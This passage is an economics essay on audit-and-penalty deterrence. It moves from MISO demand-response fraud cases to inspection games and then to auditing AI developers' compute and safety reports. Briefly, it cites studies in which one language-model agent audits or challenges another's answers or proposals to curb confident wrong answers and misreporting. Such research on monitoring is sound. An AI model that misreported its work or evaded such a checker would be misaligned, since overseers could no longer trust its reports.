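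According to the agreed facts, Voltus asked MISO in 2016 whether it would have to prove that it had customer contracts, and a MISO employee said no. Voltus then sold capacity in its first auction from ten customers who had not agreed to take part, about 8% of its total. One of them, which Voltus had enrolled for a 5 MW cut, later told Voltus that it could not reduce its power use at all. Voltus testified that it had meant to replace such customers or had later reported them to MISO as unavailable. If MISO had called for cuts and Voltus had fallen short, Voltus would have lost its payments and owed penalties.

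The sums per customer were often tiny. Voltus received $438 for one customer it had enrolled at 0.8 MW. An honest aggregator has to persuade such a customer, draw up a contract and share the money, so aggregators had a strong temptation to skip those steps while nobody was checking.

### From paper tests to real ones

MISO had tightened its testing rule in 2019. From the following year, participants had to run a real test or accept a heavier penalty if their customers failed to respond to a call. This gave honest participants a reasonable choice but did little to stop fraud. A company with no real customers could skip the test and would face the heavier penalty only if a call came. Ketchup Caddy sold more capacity in each of the next two auctions.

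In October 2021, MISO began requiring aggregators to upload the signature pages of their customer contracts. This check took little effort and did not depend on an emergency. To pass it, Ketchup Caddy would have had to forge customer signatures for hundreds of megawatts of capacity.

FERC accepted a much stricter testing rule from MISO on 17 November 2025, which applies from the 2026/27 planning year. Participants must show a real reduction each year, either in a test or by having responded to MISO's instructions the year before. In a test, most have to deliver all the capacity they registered. The Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's energy bulletin, lists fraud prevention among MISO's stated reasons for the change.

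A separate rule covers customers who promise to cut their use to a fixed level, however much they are using when the call arrives. Without a minimum starting level, a factory that promises to use no more than 2 MW could pass a test on a Sunday, when it uses 2 MW anyway. Under the new rule, the factory must start the test at or above either 80% of its maximum hourly demand or the highest level it reaches in the hours for which MISO plans its reserves, and finish at or below 2 MW.

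Participants can no longer avoid the test just by accepting a heavier penalty. MISO grants a waiver in three situations:

- The participant belongs to a demand-response programme whose regulator forbids or waives real tests.
- It belongs to a retail programme under a regulator's supervision that meets MISO's requirements. This waiver is available for 2026/27 only.
- It has responded successfully to at least one MISO instruction in the past three years and has not changed how it operates.

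The third waiver spares reliable participants an interruption that would reveal little. For others, the chance of a check no longer depends on the weather. A test can't guarantee that a customer will respond in an emergency months later, but it is very hard to pass with customers who don't know they are enrolled.

### What stricter rules cost honest participants

A yearly test requires a factory to stop some of its work when the grid doesn't need the power. Other anti-abuse measures can be more burdensome. In 2026, FERC approved a related MISO reform of accreditation, the calculation of how much capacity each participant may sell. Commissioner Judy Chang dissented, arguing that the reform would burden legitimate participants the most.

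One of Chang's objections concerns an "availability cap", which counts a participant in the emergency programme as unavailable for a whole event if it is unavailable for any hour of it. Suppose a factory has registered 10 MW, MISO has two four-hour events in a season, and the factory is available for seven of the eight hours. An hourly average would credit it with 8.75 MW, but under the cap it has missed one of the two events and may sell only 5 MW.

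Chang also objected to judging emergency participants on a single year's performance when other suppliers are judged on a three-year average. One bad season can then cut a participant's capacity sharply, and a lucky one can inflate it. The market monitor had told FERC that both methods give a comparable incentive to perform. The reform also counts planned maintenance against customers who run their own generators, although other generators are exempt. Customers who offer to respond quickly need meters that record every five minutes, but many have meters that record every fifteen.

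FERC's majority replied that recent performance is a better incentive to be available, and that participants who dislike the terms can join MISO's markets in other ways. Another commissioner voted with the majority but warned in a concurrence that the changes may leave significant demand-response resources "effectively benched". The commissioner considered the reform lawful because the law does not require FERC to choose the best available design, but urged MISO to keep working on the obstacles.

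These objections are strongest against rules that penalize ordinary misfortune. Under the accreditation rules, a factory loses income when its generator breaks, while a fraudster with no generator has no breakdowns to report and can claim to be available all year. Unless MISO verifies that claim, stricter accreditation may drive out honest participants and keep dishonest ones. The real test distinguishes between them better, because honest participants can usually pass it by doing once what they have already promised to do in an emergency.

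## How large a penalty a rare audit needs

MISO's new test covers nearly every participant every year. A regulator that can check only a few reports has to deter false reports it will never check, mainly through the penalty on those it finds.

Suppose a developer gains g from a false figure if nobody discovers it. The regulator picks reports at random at an audit rate a, and a check exposes a misreport with probability d, the detection rate. The developer's chance of being caught is then a · d. If caught, it loses the gain and pays a penalty F on top. On average, the false report earns

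(1 − ad) · g − ad · F

An honest report earns nothing extra, so honesty is at least as profitable when

F ≥ g · (1 − ad) / (ad)

If the regulator audits 5% of reports and detects 80% of the false ones it audits, a false report has a 4% chance of discovery. The penalty must then be 0.96/0.04, or 24, times the gain. The table gives the multiple for other combinations.

| Audit rate | d = 100% | d = 80% | d = 40% | d = 10% |
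|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 124 | 249 | 999 |
| 5% | 19 | 24 | 49 | 199 |
| 20% | 4 | 5.25 | 11.5 | 49 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 9 |

The audit rate and the detection rate affect deterrence only through their product, so doubling the number of audits deters misreporting as much as doubling the chance that an audit detects a misreport. If an audit finds only one misreport in ten, the penalty has to be nine times the gain from misreporting, even when the regulator audits every report.

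The developer knows g much better than the regulator does, so a regulator that wants to deter everybody has to base the penalty on the largest gain it thinks plausible.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) applies almost the same condition to trading agents built on language models, which must justify their proposals to a second agent that audits them at random. Its version also includes the effort of writing each report. A lie that takes more effort than the truth should need a smaller penalty, but the inequality printed in the paper has the two effort terms swapped.

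### What Ketchup Caddy stood to lose

The same condition gives the chance of being caught at which a fraud breaks even:

ad = g / (g + F)

Ketchup Caddy's owners gained about $1.03 million, counting interest on the partner's share, and the penalties came to $26.5 million. The scheme would therefore have broken even on average with a 3.7% chance of being caught. Auditing 5% of participants and exposing 80% of the frauds among them would have raised that chance to 4%, just enough to make the scheme unprofitable on average.

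Philip Mango went ahead anyway. He may have done no calculation at all, or his acquaintance's assurances may have led him to put the risk below 3.7%. He may also never have expected to pay $26.5 million, since most of it was charged to a company that he and his partner had already emptied. Counting only his own share of the money and his own fine, he would have broken even at a 25% chance of being caught.

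We can't tell from one case which explanation is right, and the two call for different remedies. If Mango underestimated the risk of being caught, more frequent checks would help. If he was counting on the company having no money to pay a penalty, the regulator needed a way to collect it.

Penalties in larger cases have been much smaller relative to the gain. In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient and five other companies to return about $410 million and pay a $722 million penalty. The penalty is less than twice the gain, and it deters only if the chance of being caught is above 36%. For the Voltus settlement, including its former chief executive's payment, that threshold is about 37%.

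FERC's harm-based penalty guidelines do not raise the penalty to account for schemes that go undetected. The standard economic formula (Polinsky and Shavell, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, 2005) does this by dividing the harm by the probability of detection, so that the offender pays for the harm on average. By that formula, $26.5 million was the right penalty for Ketchup Caddy's $17.6 million of harm only if about two in three such schemes are caught.

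A penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability lets an offender go ahead when the gain exceeds the harm, which makes sense for some kinds of pollution. A regulator that sees no value in what a firm gains by lying would aim to deter every lie, so it would use the condition based on the gain.

### Becker's case for rare checks and very large fines

Audits take specialists' time, while a fine moves money from the offender to the public and costs society little beyond collection. Becker (1974) studied the implications in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. He looked for the policy that minimises the sum of the damage done by offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them.

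If offenders care only about the average outcome, the state can halve the chance of conviction and double the fine without changing anybody's behaviour. This saves money on police and courts, and the state can repeat the change to save more. The cheapest policy is therefore an enormous fine with a chance of conviction close to zero.

For a regulator with 100 reports to oversee and a detection rate of 80%, cutting the number of audits from 20 to 5 raises the necessary penalty from about 5 times the gain to 24 times. Cutting it from 5 to 1 removes only four more audits but raises the penalty to 124 times the gain. Most of the reduction in audits is therefore possible before the penalty becomes unreasonably large.

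Becker saw the same pattern in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, when punishments were severe and convictions unlikely. He gave a political explanation, which was that spending less on police visibly saves money and harsher sentences seem to make up for it.

Polinsky and Shavell thought many real fines left plenty of room for this approach. In 2005, they noted that fines on American companies for health and safety violations were often minuscule compared with the companies' assets. Governments could double such fines, cut back on enforcement and deter as many violations as before.

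### Penalties that a firm cannot pay

A fine can't exceed what the offender owns. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the best fine is therefore the offender's entire wealth, and the state has to catch enough offenders to make that fine effective. If W is the most that a regulator can collect beyond the gain itself, the audit rate must be at least

a = g / (d · (g + W))

With a detection rate of 80%, deterring a firm that can pay ten times its gain from misreporting takes an audit rate of 11%. If the firm can pay only twice its gain, the rate rises to 42%. A legal cap on fines has the same effect as limited wealth, however rich the firm is.

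Polinsky and Shavell would use prison only after fines have reached their limit, because it costs the state money. They see a particular use for it inside companies, because an employer can do little worse to an employee than dismissal, which may not be enough to stop someone from rigging a bid, or presumably a test. The threat of personal prosecution adds a harsher penalty than the employer can impose. Where the offence calls only for a fine, and the employee is too poor to pay it, the company should pay.

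A penalty could also come from collateral. To enter MISO's market, Ketchup Caddy had to provide a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay on its behalf) for about $229,000, less than a quarter of what the scheme went on to earn. If FERC could have collected only that amount on top of the gain, the fraud would have been profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above 82%.

Punishing a dangerous act before it causes damage also helps. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. The owner may be unable to pay $10 million after a spill but able to pay a $1 million fine for using the tank. Similarly, a developer that could afford a heavy fine for a false safety report might go bankrupt after the kind of incident that state laws define as catastrophic.

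### Several lies for the price of one

Becker's argument also leads towards the same maximum fine for almost every offence. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), Stigler objected that offenders would then have no reason to choose a lesser offence over a worse one. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he "had just as well take $5,000".

The same problem arises within a single report. Suppose one false figure earns g and the penalty for any misreport is a flat 24g, which is just enough to deter it at a 4% chance of discovery. A developer that reports two false figures, each worth g, risks the same fine for twice the gain. If the chance of discovery stays at 4%, the developer earns 0.96g on average. Two false figures may be easier to find than one, but if each has its own 80% chance of exposure in an audit, the developer still earns about 0.75g on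 average.

Stigler would make both the penalty and the chance of detection rise with the seriousness of the offence. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the fine for the worst offence is already at its maximum, so the state can widen the gap between fines only by lowering the fine for the lesser offence. Some people who would otherwise have obeyed the law will then commit the lesser offence. Polinsky and Shavell still find the reduction worthwhile, because it draws others away from the worse one.

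One audit can uncover many kinds of violation. The regulator has to audit often enough to deter the worst of them, such as hiding an entire training run. At that rate, it can deter minor misstatements with fines well below the maximum.

### Attitudes to risk and reluctant courts

A 4% chance of losing the gain and paying a fine 24 times its size costs a firm the same on average as a 0.4% chance of losing it and paying a fine 249 times its size. A cautious firm would fear the second more, since it might not survive the fine, so rare audits with very large fines may deter it better. But Polinsky and Shavell count the fear itself as a harm, because some people break the rule whatever the fine, and exposing them to ruin makes them worse off without benefiting anyone else. If offenders are cautious enough, a smaller fine and more frequent checks are better for society, even though the checks cost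 more.

They respond to their own objection by arguing that if the law punishes only those who break a clear standard, and everybody obeys it, nobody bears the risk and the fine can be as large as before. This works only if the authorities never punish the innocent.

For offenders who enjoy risk, a 10% increase in the chance of conviction deters more than a 10% increase in the punishment. Becker thought criminals on the whole enjoy risk, citing studies of seven serious crimes across American states, so he didn't recommend near-zero detection for them. A large AI company is probably close to risk-neutral about a fine that is small relative to its assets. A start-up about to run out of money might seek risk, because it has little left to lose.

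Very large fines can also reduce the chance that anyone pays them. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive, and that English courts seldom carried out many of the death sentences the law allowed. Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders facing heavier penalties may put more effort into hiding. Suppose a regulator doubles its fine from 24 to 48 times the gain, and reluctant courts and better concealment together halve the detection rate from 80% to 40%. The fine now has to be 49 times the gain, so doubling it has not improved deterrence. Becker accepted that a moderate fine might be best in such conditions.

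### Fines on honest firms

Auditors also make mistakes. Let f be the false-finding rate, the chance that an audit of an honest report ends in a penalty. Suppose too that a developer caught lying keeps its gain, as it might if the false figure got a model to market months early and nobody can undo the launch. A lie then earns g − a · d · F on average, while an honest report loses a · f · F. Honesty pays when

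a · (d − f) · F ≥ g

Polinsky and Shavell give an equivalent formula and credit the idea to the economist Ivan Png. False findings weaken deterrence because a firm that may be fined even when it reports honestly has less to lose by lying. In the running example, a penalty of 25 times the gain is enough if auditors never accuse an honest firm. If they falsely accuse 10% of the honest firms they audit, the penalty must be 28.6 times the gain, and at 40% it must be 50 times. If auditors are as likely to accuse honest firms as dishonest ones, no penalty works.

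Raising the penalty to compensate makes honest firms pay more. At the smallest penalty that deters lying, an honest firm loses g · f/(d − f) on average, which is a seventh of the gain when f is 10%. This average doesn't depend on the audit rate, but rarer audits concentrate the loss on fewer firms. At an audit rate of 5%, one honest firm in 200 would pay 28.6 times what it could have gained by lying.

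If 5% of reports are false, an auditor with these error rates wrongly accuses more than two honest firms for every liar it catches, so most of the firms fined might be honest. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when people dislike risk, the wish to spare a large honest majority can justify a much lower fine. Fear of a mistaken penalty can also make people too careful. A developer might overstate its compute to be safe, or spend more on paperwork than the accuracy is worth.

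A tolerance band reduces false findings but lets more lies go undetected. Suppose a band cuts the false-finding rate from 10% to 1% and the detection rate from 80% to 60%. The penalty needed to deter lying then rises from 28.6 to about 34 times the gain from lying, while an honest firm's average loss falls from 14% of that gain to less than 2%. The band looks worthwhile if the regulator can collect the larger fine.

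A lower fine for firms that confess would reduce the risk further. Polinsky and Shavell consider an offender with a 10% chance of paying $1,000, which is an expected fine of $100. If the fine for confessing is $99, the offender will confess, and the law deters almost as well as before. The regulator saves the cost of an investigation, and a firm that discovers its own false figure has a reason to correct it.

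### Lies about a threshold and lies of a chosen size

So far we have assumed that a lie is worth a fixed amount. That assumption fits a compute figure close to a legal threshold, because a developer gains by reporting a total below the threshold but gains nothing more by reporting an even lower one.

A penalty proportional to the size of the misstatement can fail to deter developers just above a threshold, even though it may seem fair. Suppose that staying below Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP saves a developer $10 million and that a false report has a 4% chance of discovery. The penalty needed to deter lying is then $240 million. If the regulator charges $24 million for every 10^24 FLOP of understatement, a developer whose model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP has to understate by at least 10^25 and faces a fine of $240 million, which is enough. A developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has to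 understate by only a tenth as much, so it faces a fine of $24 million and gains about $8.6 million on average by lying.

A fixed penalty for reporting a figure on the wrong side of the line would deter both. But honest errors are also most likely to put a report on the wrong side when the true figure is close to the line, so the penalty would fall hardest on the firms whose mistakes are easiest to excuse.

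Other lies come in any size. A developer that summarises its safety tests can leave out one alarming result or twenty. The standard model for such choices comes from a 1972 paper on income tax by Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo. As restated by Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, a taxpayer with income W pays tax at rate t and decides how much income, e, to hide. If nobody finds out, the taxpayer saves t · e. With probability p, the tax office finds the hidden income and charges a higher rate θ on it, which includes the tax originally due. The taxpayer's income after tax is then

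(1 − t) · W + t · e if undiscovered

(1 − t) · W − (θ − t) · e if discovered

The taxpayer dislikes risk and chooses e to maximise expected utility, the average satisfaction from the two outcomes. It pays to hide at least some income whenever

t > p · θ

This is the earlier deterrence condition applied to each pound of income. At a 4% chance of discovery, θ must be at least 25 times the tax rate, so a taxpayer who is caught must owe the tax due plus a penalty of at least 24 times that tax. Dislike of risk affects how much the taxpayer hides but not whether they hide anything, because the risk from hiding the first few pounds is negligible.

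For example, take an income of 100, a tax rate of 30%, a 4% chance of discovery and a common assumption about risk, that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. The taxpayer hides the following amounts:

| Rate charged on discovered income, as a multiple of the tax rate | Income hidden |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 5 | 47 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 20 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 0 |

Here a penalty well below the full deterrent still removes most of the dishonesty. But when the lie is about whether a figure crosses a threshold, a developer that cares only about average profit would lie whether the penalty was twice the gain or 20 times the gain, because both fall short of the full deterrent.

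The gradual response depends on the taxpayer's dislike of risk. A taxpayer indifferent to risk would hide everything at any multiple below 25 and nothing above it. A large company may be close to indifferent, so to get a gradual response from one, a regulator could make the penalty rise faster than the misstatement, for instance with its square. Large misstatements would then become unprofitable first, but very small ones would still be profitable, as small exaggerations are in the random-call contract. To deter those too when the chance of discovery is 4%, the regulator would have to charge, on every unit of misstatement, at least 24 times what that unit earns.

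Taken literally, the tax model predicts far more cheating than there is. *Why do people pay taxes* (Dhami et al., 2007) puts the expected return on evasion at between 91% and 98.5%. At that return everybody should be tempted, yet only about 30% of taxpayers evade. Sandmo offers several explanations. In many countries employers report wages directly to the tax office, so an employee who hides them is almost certain to be caught. People may also overestimate the chance of an audit, fear disgrace or have a bad conscience. In his model, a bad conscience works like an extra tax on each pound hidden, so a smaller penalty is enough to keep some people honest.

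## Whether the auditor will really audit, and whom to pick

The deterrence condition takes the audit rate as given, but an auditor has to keep choosing to pay for audits. If the penalty has persuaded nearly every developer to report honestly, almost every audit finds nothing, and a short-staffed regulator will be tempted to skip some. Developers who expect this can safely start to misreport.

### When a larger penalty doesn't reduce lying

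Game theorists study this problem with inspection games. In a simple version, a developer decides whether to misreport while an auditor decides whether to check, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. An audit costs c, and a misreport that nobody catches does harm h. Assume for now that an audit always exposes a misreport in time to prevent the harm.

| | Developer reports honestly | Developer misreports |
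|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks | Auditor loses c, developer gets 0 | Auditor loses c, developer loses F |
| Auditor doesn't check | Both get 0 | Auditor loses h, developer gains g |

If an audit costs less than the harm it prevents, neither the auditor nor the developer can settle on one choice. If the auditor always checks, the developer reports honestly and the checks waste money. But once the auditor stops, the developer gains by lying, which makes checking worthwhile again. The game has one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), in which both choose at random.

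The auditor checks at the break-even rate from the deterrence condition, where lying and honesty pay the developer equally:

a = g / (g + F)

The developer misreports just often enough that checking and not checking cost the auditor the same. If x is the chance of a misreport, then

x · h = c, so x = c / h

With a gain of 100, a penalty of 1,900, an audit cost of 2 and a harm of 40, the auditor checks 5% of reports and developers falsify 5% of them.

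If the penalty rises to 3,900, the audit rate falls to 2.5%, but developers still misreport 5% of the time because F doesn't appear in the formula for x. The auditor responds to the larger penalty by checking less, until the expected gain from lying is the same as before. With fewer audits, slightly more misreports go undetected.

Misreporting falls only if the auditor's own costs and benefits change. Halving the cost of an audit halves the rate of misreporting, to 2.5%. A better test also helps. If an audit catches a misreport with probability d, the audit rate becomes g/(d · (g + F)) and the rate of misreporting becomes c/(d · h), so raising d from 40% to 80% cuts both rates from 12.5% to 6.25%.

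Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern when one language model answers a question and another decides whether to challenge the answer. In their formulas, the penalty on the first model affects only how often the second one intervenes, and how often the first model gives a sound answer depends on the second model's rewards. They therefore adjust both models' rewards during training, which cut confident wrong answers on programming problems by up to 52% compared with their best baselines.

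Their formula also includes the checker's loss from challenging a sound answer. A regulator faces a similar loss if politicians or the press criticise it for audits that find nothing. Suppose the embarrassment of each fruitless audit is as bad for the auditor as losing another 2. The rate of misreporting then rises from 5% to 4/42, or 9.5%.

### An auditor who moves first

The problem disappears if the auditor can announce an audit rate and be held to it. At a rate just above 5%, the developer's best response is to report honestly. The auditor then audits about one report in 20, at an average cost of 0.1 per report, compared with 2 per report for audits and uncaught misreports without the announcement. The audit rate is almost the same in both cases, so the whole saving comes from the developer knowing the rate in advance.

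A larger penalty also becomes useful again. With a penalty of 3,900, the auditor can announce an audit rate just above 2.5% and keep everybody honest for half the money. Becker's case for rare checks and large fines therefore holds only if the auditor can make a binding promise.

Game theorists call this arrangement inspector leadership. Michael Maschler introduced it in 1966, building on Melvin Dresher's 1962 model of arms-control inspections for the RAND Corporation. The survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents it as a natural fit for inspection problems in general. It also works when tests sometimes raise false alarms. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspected party told the procedures in advance will comply.

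*Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* gives the example of police choosing between heavy and light speed checks. Police who can't commit in advance always choose light checks, which suit them better whatever drivers do, while police who can commit run heavy checks 20% of the time. The 2011 paper also notes that the police may not know how much drivers gain from speeding, and that a tourist may not know how strictly the police enforce the limit. AI developers have lawyers to tell them the audit rate, but a regulator could easily misjudge how much they gain from a false figure.

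Dresher's model also lets the inspected party count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use over four quarters and the penalty is 19 times the gain from cheating. The best plan is to give each of the first three quarters a 1/23 chance of the visit, and otherwise to wait for the last. The inspector mostly saves the visit because the threat of it keeps the other side honest. But there is a 13% chance that the visit comes before the last quarter, and the inspected party can then cheat without risk for the rest of the year.

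This happens because Dresher's inspector can catch a violation only while it is going on, but an auditor of training compute can look back at records from earlier in the year. If the regulator waits until the year is over to draw reports for audit, no developer can learn during the year that it is safe from one.

### Who keeps the fines

In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses this case to work out how often inspectors should check. If the fare is f, the fine is b and checking a passenger costs e, inspectors check a share f/b of passengers, and a share e/b travel without a ticket. A larger fine reduces fare-dodging even if the transport company can't commit to an inspection rate in advance, because the company keeps the fines and so has more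 reason to look for offenders.

In this equilibrium the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. Avenhaus found that Munich was checking at about the right rate, and attributed the shortfall in fines partly to regular fare-dodgers who recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

If the auditor in the developer's game kept the penalty, the rate of misreporting would fall from 5% to c/(h + F), or about 0.1%. Keeping the penalty therefore seems a useful substitute for commitment, but it is dangerous if the auditor can also commit. Announcing an audit rate of 5.1% would bring honest reports and no income. If the auditor instead announced 4.9%, just too low to deter anybody, it would collect an average of 93 per report in penalties. It would be about 55 better off after subtracting 38 for the harm done by uncaught misreports and the small cost of the audits.

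*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder version of this conflict. Its auditor checks whether AI companies have removed people's personal data from trained models on request, and values both compliance and revenue from fines, net of costs. The auditor is always better off overall if it announces how intensively it will inspect. But if it cares enough about revenue, it announces fewer inspections than it would have made in secret, and companies comply less. A regulator that publishes its audit rate should therefore not depend on fines for its income.

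### Making the announced rate believable

A regulator that announces a 5% audit rate still has a reason to audit less once developers believe it. Publishing the rate, along with the number of audits completed each year, makes a broken promise easier to notice. Publishing these figures doesn't help developers cheat, because they still can't tell which reports the auditor will pick. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) compare this to cryptography, where a good method stays secure even when everyone knows how it works.

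A public draw goes further, because anyone can see which audits the regulator owes. Von Stengel describes the inspector as spinning a roulette wheel whose odds others can verify, and suggests that a treaty could include a public randomisation device. For AI reports, the procedure might run as follows:

1. The regulator publishes the audit rate for each kind of claim and a rule for turning a random number into a selection.
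2. Developers file their reports by a fixed date. They also lock the records behind them by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the files that would no longer match if anyone altered them.
3. After that date, a source that neither side controls, such as a national lottery, produces a random number.
4. Anyone can apply the rule to the number and see which claims the regulator has to audit.

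The random number has to be drawn after the developer files its claims and locks its records. If the developer knew the number before filing, it could confine its lies to claims the auditor wouldn't check. If it learned the number after filing but before locking its records, it could alter the records for the selected claims. The public draw also prevents the regulator from sparing a favoured company or targeting another. A fingerprint can't show that the records were true or complete when the developer locked them, so the auditor still has to test that.

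The regulator also needs money for the audits it has promised, in a budget that it can't spend on anything else. *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* points out that setting aside too much ties up resources that could do more good elsewhere, and looks for the smallest budget that can deliver a given audit rate. The budget needed depends on how the regulator draws reports. If it has 200 reports and draws each one separately at 5%, it will audit ten on average, but in about 4% of years it will need to audit 16 or more. If it draws exactly ten, each report still has a 5% chance of being audited, and a budget for ten audits is always enough.

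None of these measures forces the auditor to audit thoroughly. An auditor who expects honest reports can save money by doing the required number of audits superficially. This lowers the detection rate and weakens deterrence as much as skipping audits would.

### Choosing by what was reported

A regulator can do better than giving every report the same chance of an audit. Economists have studied this problem since 1979, when Robert Townsend asked how a lender should treat a borrower whose profits only the borrower can see. It became known as costly state verification, because checking the books costs money. If the lender can't decide at random whether to check, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The lender checks the books whenever the borrower claims to be unable to make the agreed payment, and only then. The lender can ignore reports of high profits because no borrower would overstate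 profits in order to repay more.

Auditors usually don't need to check every low report to keep people honest. If the penalty is 19 times the gain from lying, a 5% chance of an audit deters a lie as well as a certain audit does, at a twentieth of the cost. Kim Border and Joel Sobel worked out random audit schemes in 1987 for a collector who can't see how wealthy people are. The collector should audit people more often the less wealth they report. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025) continues this research, and treats a scheme as efficient if no other scheme collects more from every type of person while auditing each of them less.

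Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that when people dislike risk, the best scheme audits at random and rewards people found honest. The reward deters lying just as a penalty does, because a liar who is audited doesn't receive it. A reward of R lowers the required audit rate to g/(g + F + R), which is most useful when the law caps the penalty. With a gain g of 100 and a penalty F of at most 900, the regulator has to audit 10% of reports, or 5% if it adds a reward of 1,000. But each honest developer would receive 50 on average, while the regulator would save only 0.1 per report in audit costs. A modest reward, such as reimbursing an honest developer for the staff time an audit took, seems more realistic.

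In some settings, the high reports are the riskiest. Siemroth (2023), in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, studies departments that spend an organisation's money and finds that, in most cases, the organisation should audit only sufficiently large spending. People claiming welfare benefits also gain by exaggerating their needs, one of the cases Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) have in mind in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. In one of their examples, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and a false claim to the higher payment costs the applicant 4 if an audit exposes it. Lying stops paying once the agency audits more than a quarter of the higher claims. Auditing the lower claims achieves nothing, because nobody gains by making one falsely.

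Audits deter lying less reliably when the agency has a fixed number of them instead of a fixed audit rate. Suppose there are 100 applicants and the agency can audit 20. If everybody is honest, 50 people claim the higher payment and each faces a 40% chance of an audit, so no one wants to lie. If everybody lies, all 100 claim it, the chance falls to 20%, and lying is profitable. Either situation can persist. Das and colleagues prove that with 25 audits or fewer, no way of allocating them can rule out the equilibrium in which everybody lies. A regulator of AI developers would need to keep some audits in reserve for years when it receives an unusual number of suspicious reports.

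They also ask whether the agency should adjust its audit rates after seeing the overall pattern of reports. Under their assumptions, it gains nothing by doing so. But those assumptions include having so many applicants that no single one can affect the pattern, which wouldn't be true of a handful of AI developers.

### Reports just under 10^25 FLOP

With compute, the low reports are the risky ones, and under the AI Act a developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to notify the European Commission. If the Commission chose whom to audit only from the notifications, it would check the developers who had accepted the extra duties and miss those with a reason to lie. To catch them, it would have to include models below that threshold, which means asking their developers for a compute figure.

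Every report that a large developer could plausibly make needs some chance of an audit. If the auditor checked only reports slightly below the threshold, say between 7 × 10^24 and 10^25, a developer whose model took 2 × 10^25 would report 6 × 10^24 and be safe. The chance of an audit can be smaller for reports further below the threshold, because a larger understatement should be easier to detect. The following table assumes a penalty 19 times the gain and uses illustrative detection rates.

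| Reported compute (FLOP) | Smallest understatement that avoids the threshold | Assumed detection rate | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 × 10^24 | 5% | 40% | 12.5% |
| 5 × 10^24 | 50% | 80% | 6.25% |
| 10^24 | 90% | 100% | 5% |

The detection rate near the threshold could be much lower than 40%. A 5% understatement is well within the Commission's 30% margin for honest error, so the auditor would have to show that the developer knew a more accurate figure.

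The regulator can leave many small companies out of the draw. Even at full speed, 100 H100 chips running for 30 days perform only about 2.6 × 10^23 operations. A start-up that has never had access to more compute than that can't be hiding a model above the threshold, although the regulator would need its cloud provider or chip supplier to confirm how much it had.

### A lower penalty for owning up

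Some developers will discover after filing that a figure is wrong, perhaps because an employee lied or the logs contained an error. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can offer people who report their own violations a lower penalty without weakening deterrence, as in the earlier example of the $99 fine for confessing.

The figures from the inspection game show how low the penalty for owning up should be. If the audit rate is 6%, slightly more than deterrence requires, a developer that keeps quiet about a false figure has a 6% chance of losing its gain of 100 and paying 1,900, an average loss of 120. Owning up costs it the gain plus the reduced penalty, so it will come forward if the reduced penalty is below 20, about 1% of the full one.

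The offer has to end before the public draw. If a developer could still confess after the draw, it would lie every time and confess only when its report was selected. It would keep 100 in 94% of cases and pay 20 in the other 6%, for an average profit of almost 93.

Sometimes a developer can't give back everything it gained. Suppose it keeps 50 of the 100 whatever happens. With a reduced penalty of 20, it could lie, confess before the draw and come out 30 ahead. To prevent this, the reduced penalty must be at least 50. It must also be no more than 67, or the developer would do better to stay silent. The more the developer can keep, the narrower this range becomes.

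### Too few developers for a lottery

Most of these models assume many reports, but only a few companies train the largest AI systems. At a yearly audit rate of 5%, a given company has a 77% chance of going five years without an audit. With six companies, the chance that none is audited in that time is 21%. The auditor would get little practice. Unless the regulator drew names in public, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was keeping its promise or had stopped auditing.

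In a small group, companies that escape an audit also learn from it about their own chance of being inspected. Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, analyse an inspector who can visit at most one of two firms in each period, so a visit to one leaves the other free from inspection. In a real industry, the second firm might hear about the visit within hours.

It would be better to visit every company every year and use the draw to choose which claims and records to check. If a developer's reports contain 100 separate claims a year and the auditor checks each with a probability of 5%, the developer can expect about five checks a year, and the chance of none is below 1%. A single false claim still has only a 5% chance of being checked, so the penalty for it has to be as large as before. But a developer that has falsified ten claims has a 40% chance of having at least one of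 them checked.

The claims needn't all have the same chance of being audited. Blocki and colleagues study an auditor with limited capacity and many targets, such as a hospital checking whether its staff have looked at patients' records without good reason. The auditor also sets the punishment, but harsh penalties do harm by making the workplace fearful. In the best plan, the auditor either leaves a target unchecked or checks it just often enough that violating there is no more attractive than violating at the most tempting target. Avenhaus reports a similar result from arms control, where inspectors should put more effort into the places where violators would gain the most.

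If a developer could gain 100, 50 and 10 by falsifying three claims, and the penalty for each false claim is 1,900, the auditor needs to check them at rates of 5%, 2.6% and 0.5%. This takes little more than half as many checks as auditing all three at 5%. A compute figure close to a legal threshold would probably be among the claims most worth falsifying, and the auditor could check it every year by sampling the training records behind it.

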